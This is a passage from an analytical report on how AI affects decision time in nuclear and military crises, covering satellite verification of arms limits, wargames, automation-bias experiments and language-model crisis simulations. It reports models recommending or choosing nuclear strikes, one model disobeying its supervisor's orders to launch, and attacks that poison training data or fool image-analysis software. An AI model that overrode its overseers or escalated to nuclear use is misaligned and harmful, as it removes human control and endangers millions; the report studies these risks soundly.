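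Phua suggests that governments decide whether to delay a response by asking whether it is visible, whether they can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their later options. Redirecting a satellite raises few concerns on any of these counts. Moving troops to a border is visible but reversible, while a public promise to defend an ally is meant to be hard to take back.

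The Ukrainian case shows that caution can be harmful too. Several governments withheld weapons because they feared provoking Russia, and Russia invaded anyway. Ukraine's commander-in-chief wanted to mobilize faster, but political leaders held him back. Phua's questions are probably most useful for identifying steps a government can safely take early. For instance, the White House had a group called the Tiger Team plan detailed responses to a possible Russian invasion. This made use of the warning without requiring anyone to be sure of Putin's intentions.

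### Checking nuclear limits without inspectors

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped complying with the treaty's verification and notification rules, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026).

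The United States and Russia have not agreed on a replacement for New START. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had shown no interest in Moscow's offer to keep the old limits and wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November, Russian state media reported that Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026), but a general statement like that does not bring inspectors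 back.

Remote monitoring can still reveal a lot. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia's suspension, the US State Department judged "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. However, the United States could still draw on what inspectors had learned earlier, and that knowledge is ageing. The judgement also does not rule out smaller violations. Outside researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021, as Korda (2026) recounts in *Eyes in the Sky*.

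Morić and Korda propose that the United States and Russia keep the New START limits and help each other verify them by satellite. One side would choose a silo and a time, and the other would open that silo as a satellite passed overhead. Bombers would carry large painted codes. AI would count the bombers in radar images, and a camera satellite would read the codes when the sky was clear. To show how many warheads a missile carried, its owner would remove the nose cover. Satellite images would show how many cones were inside but could not distinguish warheads from decoys, so the count would give only the maximum number of warheads.

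The chance of catching a cheat depends heavily on how often satellites pass. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours. If a satellite passed every 24 hours and Russia loaded missiles at random times, each loading would have a 50 percent chance of escaping notice. Ten separate loadings would all escape only about once in 1,000 attempts:

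0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

Because satellite orbits are predictable, Russia could begin each loading just after one pass and finish before the next. To detect the loading, satellites would have to pass more often than every 12 hours. AI can examine the extra images, but taking them would require launching more satellites.

Stored warheads are harder to monitor. Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 non-strategic nuclear weapons, and it keeps some of them close to the units that would launch them. Morić and Korda suggest covering the access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, so that a truck would leave a mark radar could detect. Software would compare successive images and alert inspectors. Satellites do not currently watch such sites continuously and would often miss a convoy, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that nothing has moved.

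An agreement could also give leaders more time by requiring countries to take their warheads apart and store the pieces in different places. Reassembly might then take weeks or months, and a leader who saw it begin could start negotiating long before any missile was ready. Monitoring would help each side believe that the other was complying. Without an agreement, a state could still volunteer evidence about its own forces, which UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) calls demonstrative verification.

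States may refuse to reveal this much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue, according to an article in War on the Rocks, that the access needed to reassure a rival can also expose weaknesses the rival could later exploit. Mobile missiles are the clearest case, because tracking them raises the value of striking first. Morić and Korda would let states remove or hide the markings on launchers when they leave base on patrol. This would make the count less certain but help protect second-strike capability.

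AI may also help verify limits on nuclear testing. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) explores using machine learning to estimate the size of very small nuclear tests from the radiation they leave behind. The paper notes that the verifying country would fully control only the training of the models. That country would have to consider whether the country under inspection had tampered with the rest of the process, and an accurate model alone could not rule this out.

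### Deception and fabricated evidence

A rival can try to fool the analyst, the software or both. It might put an inflatable missile in an empty silo or cover a real missile. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) examines threats to AI analysis of satellite images. Researchers have designed printed patterns that can stop software from recognizing an aircraft, and have shown that tampering with the training data can plant a hidden weakness in the software. An analyst might notice a strangely painted bomber at once, but only if the software passes the image on.

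A simpler way to deceive monitoring software is to repeat deployments until they seem normal. Russia massed troops near Ukraine in April 2021, withdrew some of them, and held a large exercise in September. Software that learns what is normal from recent activity might have come to treat large deployments as routine. Sweijs and colleagues found that officials made a similar mistake, because Russia's earlier shows of force and limited operations led them to expect more of the same. Designers could reduce this risk by having the software look for items that an exercise seldom needs, such as blood supplies, although a rival that knew this could send blood to its exercises.

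Fabricated media create a different problem. In March 2022 a fake video showed Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and he quickly denied it, but a forged satellite image of missile launchers leaving their base could be harder to disprove. Analysts can check such an image by comparing its shadows and viewing angle with satellite orbits. They used this method in 2019 to work out which spy satellite had probably taken an image Trump posted. A forger could get those details right, so a careful government would also want a second image from an independent satellite.

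Waiting a day for that image would matter little during a months-long build-up, but in the last hours before an expected attack it could use up all the time gained by earlier detection. The possibility of forgery also gives governments an excuse to reject genuine pictures. In 2021 the doubters mostly accepted that the Russian troops were there and disputed only their purpose. In a future crisis, a government that did not want to act could also dispute that the troops were there.

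## Experiments and exercises with human decision-makers

In experiments, researchers can put many people through the same simulated crisis and change one thing about it, such as the amount of warning or the quality of the software. This partly makes up for being unable to rerun real events like those of the winter of 2021.

### What players knew about a rival's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two wargames that the Washington think tank ran in early 2023 to learn how a rival's AI affects crisis decisions. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, played "Green State", which had promised to defend a small ally against "Purple State", a nuclear-armed rival. The organizers randomly split the players into two groups that differed only in what they were told about Purple's AI. One group received an intelligence estimate of its capabilities, while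 the other learned only that Purple had AI of unknown extent.

In the first round, each player chose three responses to a standoff from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple struck two of the ally's bases and killed four Green advisers. In the third, it hit Green's early-warning radars and airfields and threatened to use nuclear weapons. CSIS had fixed Purple's moves in advance, though the players did not know this.

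The two groups did not differ significantly in which responses they chose, how severe those responses were, which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. The one significant difference came in the third round, when players who did not know Purple's capabilities chose a stronger conventional counterattack, hoping to "escalate to de-escalate".

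CSIS takes the lack of other differences as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory, but with only 14 or 15 players in each group, the games could have missed a large effect. If half of each group had chosen the same response, the true gap between the groups could still have been as wide as 36 percentage points, at 95 percent confidence. CSIS would have needed about 390 players per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point gap. The players also discussed the crisis with each other, so they were not 29 independent cases.

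The significant result is also weak, because CSIS made at least six comparisons, and six independent tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive. CSIS calls for more players, and for games that compare different levels of AI, including no AI.

These games varied what players knew about the AI of their rival, Purple. No player had an AI adviser, so the games cannot show whether one would save or waste time. The players' discussions are more informative. Players in both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and ships, but worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake this for preparation to attack. Some players who knew Purple's capabilities wanted to attack its decision-making systems to slow the crisis down and give people a chance to respond. That might have worked, but Purple's leaders could also have taken it for the start of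 a larger attack. Other players feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software giving advice based on old information.

### An AI adviser in a Taiwan blockade

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment. Chivvis and Kavanagh asked experts on technology and the region to respond to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences.

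The experts immediately asked how the assistant worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to compare its advice with that of the people around the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh had expected AI to save analysts time, and it still might, but they concluded that it could also slow the decision.

Only some of this delay is usable decision time, meaning time the group spends weighing its options. Comparing the AI's proposals with those of human experts counts, but checking the AI's data and finding out how it works do not, because the group is still establishing what it can believe. Chivvis and Kavanagh give no timings, but most of the delay they describe seems to be spent on checking.

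Whether the delay caused by an AI assistant does harm depends on the deadline. Suppose a group has planned a three-hour discussion, and the assistant prompts an hour of questions about itself and half an hour of debate about an option nobody had considered. If the deadline is the next morning, the meeting can run 90 minutes longer, and the group spends half an hour more on the crisis than it had planned. If the group must decide by the end of the third hour, it has only two hours for the crisis. A blockade would probably allow the longer meeting, but a missile warning would not.

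Officials could do some of the checking before a crisis. Chivvis and Kavanagh think that training and prior experience might determine whether AI helps. People who had used the assistant for a year would need fewer explanations, though they might also stop asking for them. One expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, because staff might hesitate to contradict it. If they did, the group would decide quickly but skip much of the deliberation that the extra time was meant to allow.

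The workshop also considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would need time to establish that it was fake, and meanwhile the public might demand a tougher response. Proof might come too late to calm people down. The video would therefore use up decision time while adding political pressure to decide sooner.

This was a single workshop with an imaginary assistant and no comparison group. A real system could have answered the experts' questions in seconds, although they would still have had to decide whether to believe the answers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes a larger workshop, where more than 60 officials, technical experts and others discussed four imagined worlds with different levels of AI in nuclear command. That workshop was also designed to prompt discussion, not to measure anything.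 A direct test would give similar teams the same crisis and deadline, give half of them a working AI adviser, and record how long each team spent on checking and on weighing options.

### Following a machine's advice against the clock

Researchers have measured automation bias much more precisely, though in simpler tasks. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues helped define the term in the 1990s. The bias leads people to miss problems because the machine raised no alarm (errors of omission) and to follow its advice when it is wrong (errors of commission).

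In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five examples. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds. In most rounds, they next received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

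Overall, participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and 16 percent for those with the most. A moderate background may therefore make people more willing to rely on AI than either a minimal or an extensive one. But changing an answer was often the right thing to do, so these figures measure reliance rather than error.

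Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured how often people followed wrong AI advice. In May 2025, they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all the easier trials with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent and 18.2 percent, respectively.

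The cadets' training may explain the difference, although Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 percent in the practice rounds against the public's 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's reliability, changing their answers almost twice as often when it was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing.

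Both groups seemed to make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct AI advice, far more often. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did this in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures are probably too high. The number of trials used to calculate them is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include participants who already had the right answer and kept it. Even so, some participants did ignore good advice.

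These results are hard to apply to missile warning. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, whereas warning software would be right about almost every signal. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so experienced warning officers could be more trusting than the cadets were. The officers would also have colleagues to consult and minutes rather than seconds to decide.

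The experiment could not detect errors of omission, such as missing a real launch because the software had filtered it out. It also cannot isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds hid more of the aircraft as well.

### Fifteen minutes as president

The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the researcher Moritz Kütt developed the "Nuclear Biscuit", a virtual-reality simulation that puts a participant in the president's place. According to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from Kütt's Hamburg institute, IFSH, the participant learns that nuclear missiles are heading for the United States and has 15 minutes to respond. The available strikes would kill between 5 million and 45 million people.

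Weiner and Kütt ran their studies from September to December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. That December, in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt said that most participants so far had chosen an escalatory option and very few had decided not to respond. Riles's later interview with Weiner reports that two-thirds of participants launched, even though they had heard that the alarm might be false. The researchers doubt that any president would decide rationally in that situation.

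Lewis, Gates and Blair all think a real president would have less than fifteen minutes. If two-thirds of people launch even with fifteen, software that adds three or four minutes to a shorter window might not change many decisions. But we can't tell from a launch rate under one deadline what the same people would have done with an hour.

The choice of options may have affected participants' decisions as much as time pressure did. All three options that the simulated advisers presented were strikes, so participants had to think of refusing them all. Weiner later tested this in a survey experiment, which Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) describes. More people declined to launch when the list included an explicit option not to. Some of them would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner concludes that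 such people had not wanted to launch but, in the simulated crisis, had not thought to reject all the options.

If she is right, adding one line to a briefing could prevent some launches even if the president had no more time to decide. The choice of options also mattered in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, where adding a smaller strike raised support for nuclear use. Software could draw up three strikes in seconds and leave the president more time to choose among them, but the extra time might not help much if the software left out the option of waiting.

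None of these participants had a president's advisers or responsibilities, and launch rates do not show how they used their time. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the simulations and follow-up interviews for *Nuclear Biscuit*. Researchers could use them to measure how much of the 15 minutes participants spent weighing options and how much trying to understand what was happening.

### Confidence in a secret weapon

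A government may become more willing to attack if AI gives it a new way to disable its rival's forces. The best experimental evidence on this comes from cyber weapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second, more intense scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

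The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Some teams had a "vulnerability", meaning the neighbour could do the same to them. Others had both or neither.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
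| Vulnerability only | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Only about ten did in the second, so the gap between 21 and 11 percent depends on a few decisions. The evidence linking exploits to nuclear use is stronger. If exploits made no difference and half the teams had one, the chance that all ten launches would come from teams with an exploit would be about 1 in 1,000.

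These results challenge the simple pre-emption model. The teams with only a vulnerability stood to lose the use of their weapons by waiting, yet none of them struck first. Many of their players said the vulnerability had made them more cautious, and some doubted that their own weapons would work. The model leaves out the possibility that a vulnerability that makes waiting more dangerous also makes striking first less useful.

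Teams with an exploit often planned to combine it with air strikes or other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability wrote that it would attack the neighbour's nuclear command system "to buy time in preventing nuclear attack". A real neighbour might have seen this as the start of a first strike and would then have had less time to decide.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is more dangerous than uncertainty. Some of the players' confidence was reasonable, because the handout gave the exploit a high probability of success. Better evidence of overconfidence comes from the teams without an exploit, just over 30 percent of which included one in their plans in the second scenario. Players also tended to trust their own exploit more than they feared the neighbour's, although the two handouts were worded almost identically.

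Vulnerable teams also protected their ability to retaliate by giving up some control over it. Some planned to automate nuclear launches or to let lower-level commanders order them. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command system. A government that did this would no longer fear losing its chance to respond, but its leaders would have no decision time if the system misread an attack.

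The game had no live opponent, so teams never saw how the neighbour would react. Only about one in six players had nuclear expertise, and about as many had cyber expertise. Military AI might also affect people differently from a cyber weapon that may stop working at any moment. Still, a team that believed AI had located all of its rival's missile launchers would presumably face a similar temptation.

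### Machine accidents and automated threats

People may also be less patient with a rival's AI-enabled weapons than with its human operators. In an experiment by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, which Chivvis and Kavanagh describe, participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) studies more broadly how AI affects military decisions.

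One possible explanation is that people assume a machine's owner intended its behaviour. Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts had trouble interpreting Chinese actions once they suspected that an AI was choosing them, because aggressive behaviour might reflect either the AI's design or a malfunction. If leaders assume the behaviour was intended, they may not use the time they have to check whether it was an accident. This last point is an inference, because the experiment measured willingness to retaliate, not speed.

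*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) used a wargame to study how autonomous systems affect deterrence. It argues that these systems create more chances for misperception. Deterrence has mostly involved people trying to understand other people. With thinking machines, people must also understand the rival's software, and the software on each side must interpret the actions of people and of other software. The paper recommends studying how new systems and ways of using them could cause escalation, and running more wargames. More games are a sensible step because a single game can reveal a danger but not how likely it is.

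A government might even give up its decision time to frighten a rival. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether this could work. The researchers asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision to launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected such an attack.

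In the first survey, of 800 members of the public, automation made respondents think Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out its threat, and made them more reluctant to defy it. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, used less dramatic wording. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

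The researchers then tested 117 members of Parliament, using the second survey's wording. On average, the MPs thought a Russian launch was about equally likely whether Putin decided (38.5 percent) or the automated system did (39.1 percent), but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would then be easier to explain to voters.

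Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries against automating nuclear launch. They add that a real government would struggle to prove it had automated launch, whereas in the surveys British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real government could bluff about automation, keeping its own time to decide while its rival planned for a system that left no time for a human decision.

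## Crisis simulations played by language models

Most of the AI advice in those experiments was either imaginary or randomly right or wrong. Researchers have also had real language models play leaders or advisers in simulated crises to see what they recommend. The results vary widely, even for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers in one test and in every English-language run of another. Much of that gap comes from how the tests were designed, so describing a model as hawkish or cautious tells readers little unless they also know what task it was given.

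### The first simulations

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an influential early simulation that Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024. Five models each played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five escalated at first, and none de-escalated as the simulation went on. But peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear moves were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers.

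In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis for *Human vs. Machine*. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts and gave different answers when details of the scenario changed.

In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer language models, including some that reason at length before answering. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk of catastrophic actions, and in some simulations a model disobeyed its supervisor's orders and launched a nuclear strike.

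### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a much more elaborate simulation, reported in *AI Arms and Influence*. In 21 games, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played each other or themselves as leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The seven scenarios were a test of an alliance, a race for minerals, two shifts in the balance of power, fear of a first strike, a threat to the regime, and a standoff over territory.

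On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They could choose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Any move at the nuclear level carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made the move more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

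In 95 percent of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which in these games meant strikes on military targets. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic attack. The first figure may be somewhat too high, because it seems to count every move above the threshold, including two that are only threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war.

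Eight of the 30 actions were concessions of some kind, and no model ever chose one. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened about 7 percent of the time. Rivals de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

The scoring helps explain this. The side that escalated further in a given turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a concession lost territory and earned little in the scoring. These games gave no points for saving several cities from destruction, which a real leader might do by giving up a disputed border post.

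### What the deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had a limit of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the end won. In the table, 100 stands for all-out conventional war, 125 for the first nuclear signal and 450 for the first nuclear use.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline |
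|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0% | 75% |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. It crossed the nuclear-use threshold in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one 20-turn game, it acted with restraint for 18 turns and then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident escalated the strikes into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had expected a conventional attack, because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened.

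This seems to support the fear that deadlines make AI advice more dangerous, but the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways. In one, whichever side struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat would destroy the regime. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. But he reports that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate even when the scenario called for a first strike, so the deadline probably mattered.

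The deadline in these games limited the number of turns, but a model could reason as fully on its last turn as on its first. The games therefore show what a losing player does when it has no later chance to recover. This is closer to the German generals' fear of waiting in 1914 than to a president having six minutes to assess a missile warning.

Deadlines can push models towards agreement as well. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested models in timed negotiations. They closed the most deals when every turn included a reminder to act with urgency, fewer when they saw a countdown in seconds, and fewest when they were told the time limit only at the start. Avoiding failure depended on reaching a deal in these negotiations and on territory in Payne's games, so a deadline may simply push a model harder towards whatever the game rewards.

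### What makes a model recommend war

Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, tested a different form of time pressure, a closing window of opportunity. He asked GPT-4o-mini, in the role of a national leader, to rate from 0 to 100 whether it would order a military intervention. Across five scenarios, he varied seven facts, such as the likely casualties and the public's support, and ran each of the 640 combinations 100 times.

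Strong public support raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. International condemnation lowered it by about 9 and heavy civilian casualties by about 6. A window that was closing soon raised the score by only about 1 point compared with one that would stay open for a year.

In the one scenario that Chupilkin repeated with other models, the window raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score by 19 points and GPT-4o's by less than 2. The Claude result is hard to interpret because that model also became less willing to invade when victory was more likely, and Chupilkin suspects that it struggled with the scenario. Still, officials cannot assume that telling an AI adviser "it is now or never" has no effect.

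The weight given to the chance of victory is also a problem, because somebody has to estimate that chance. If Putin's officials had given a model like GPT-4o-mini the forecast of an easy victory that he already believed, it would probably have recommended the invasion more strongly, and he would have had another source of advice that supported his view.

### Tests of newer models

Two studies from August 2026 include models newer than Payne's. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model recommended one of five options: not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. The researchers changed which country the model was advising, added alarming sentences to some versions, and asked every question five times.

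Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to these scenarios. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual nuclear policies.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. More consistent models were not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

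*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a much harsher test. On the last move of a ten-round game, each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons. A launch would win immediately, with no possibility of retaliation. The prompt said the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians.

GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in at least 83 percent of English-language runs, even when their side was winning. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead, but launched in 90 percent of runs when it was behind. That resembles GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's deadline games, where it stopped showing restraint once restraint meant certain defeat.

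Language also affected the launch rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6, playing the winning side, launched in 40 percent of runs in English and never in Japanese. When Touchent instructed the model to write out all of its analysis in English, the launch rate rose to 93 percent. With the same English prompt but analysis in Japanese, it was 37 percent. More written reasoning did not make this model more careful, which suggests that an AI adviser with time to deliberate may not counsel restraint.

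Companies have since released newer models, and these results may not apply to them.

### Why one model gives such different results

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, so differences between models cannot explain its results.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Arms and Influence*, no deadline | Command a country for up to 40 turns and gain territory | 17% of games |
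| *AI Arms and Influence*, deadline | Command a country for 12 to 20 turns and hold more territory at the end | All games |
| Touchent, in English | Advise on one final move, with victory certain after a launch | All runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a single answer | Under 2% of answers |

Part of the difference is arithmetic. A long game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon. If it did so on 2 percent of turns, independently of what had happened before, it would do so at least once in a third of 20-turn games:

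1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

The rest probably comes from the goals and from what each game left out. Payne's scoring rewarded escalation, and Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move. The model's role seems to have mattered less, since the adviser in Touchent's test was as ready to launch as the commander in Payne's deadline games. But no study has changed the role alone, so this is only an impression from comparing quite different tests.

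Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead point to a bias towards escalation in the models' training data. They add that governments' public statements exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. This would explain why models threaten so readily, but it explains less well why GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use in one test and always did in another.

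### Changing the instructions

If wording has this much influence, users might be able to make a model more cautious. Elbaum and Panter tested this with a version of Rivera and colleagues' simulation and a small model, Mistral-7B. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard case because its developers had done relatively little to train it away from harmful answers. They ran the simulation ten times for each change.

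| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 28% |
| Ask the model to consider ways to de-escalate | 57% |
| Make the model's answers much less random | 48% |

Nuclear attacks fell from about six across the ten runs to none when the models were asked to consider de-escalation. The simulated countries still became more hostile over the two weeks, but much less than without the request.

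Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a careless prompt can make a model look more dangerous than it needs to be. But they did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims, and prompts can also make models escalate more. All eight models in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, escalated more when the prompt framed the situation around coercion. In a real crisis, a frightened official could easily type sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic strike. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, such sentences increased three models' use of nuclear options by 4 to 8 percentage points.

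### When restraint fails

A cautious adviser might still leave a leader worse off. In December 2023, George Mason University ran a Taiwan crisis game with two American councils, one of people and one played by GPT-4. Jaffer and Jones (2024) report in *Artificial Instinct* that a staff team played China and responded to each council separately over three turns.

The human council authorized force to reach a stranded US destroyer, ordered a cyber operation, imposed sweeping sanctions and began escorting merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 recommended diplomacy, defensive measures and narrow sanctions. China backed down against the human council but seized the islands of Kinmen and Matsu and prepared to invade Taiwan when it faced GPT-4.

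On this evidence, an adviser that counsels delay can lose an option the leader values. But the evidence is thin. It comes from a single game, in which the players on the China team were American and had heard some of the human council's discussions. The human council had also decided not to defend the two islands by force, so the China team was reacting to what it thought the United States might do elsewhere.

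GPT-4 was more useful as a source of ideas. It suggested evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a public information campaign, none of which the human council had considered. The players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas and often adopted them. But GPT-4 sometimes ignored parts of its instructions.

A model can recommend severe actions in restrained language. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students in four exercises. The models explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability, but in the exercises with a second round, every model chose more severe actions than in the first. The students also escalated, but moderately. A leader who read only a model's explanation might underestimate how severe its advice was.

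### Leaders who receive the advice

None of these simulations included a leader who had to decide what to do with a model's recommendation. Payne's models played the leaders themselves, and the George Mason exercise assumed that the president would adopt whatever each council proposed. A real president could reject the advice, ask for another option or call the rival's leader. Experiments with people give better evidence of how often that would happen.

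The menus also left out some of the advice most relevant to decision time. In the test by Jensen and colleagues, a model could not recommend asking for more information, consulting allies or sending a private message. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19 percent of the time. Across all the topics tested, the alternatives models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a model would advise a president to wait ten minutes for data from a second satellite.

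An armed force would also add its own instructions, documents and tools to a model, which could make it more or less cautious than the public version. Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) reported a comment on Payne's results by Tong Zhao, a researcher at Princeton, who said that very short timelines may give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI. If so, leaders would depend on a model most when time was short, and in Payne's games a deadline turned GPT-5.2 from the most restrained player into one of the most aggressive.

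## Automated systems observed in markets and war

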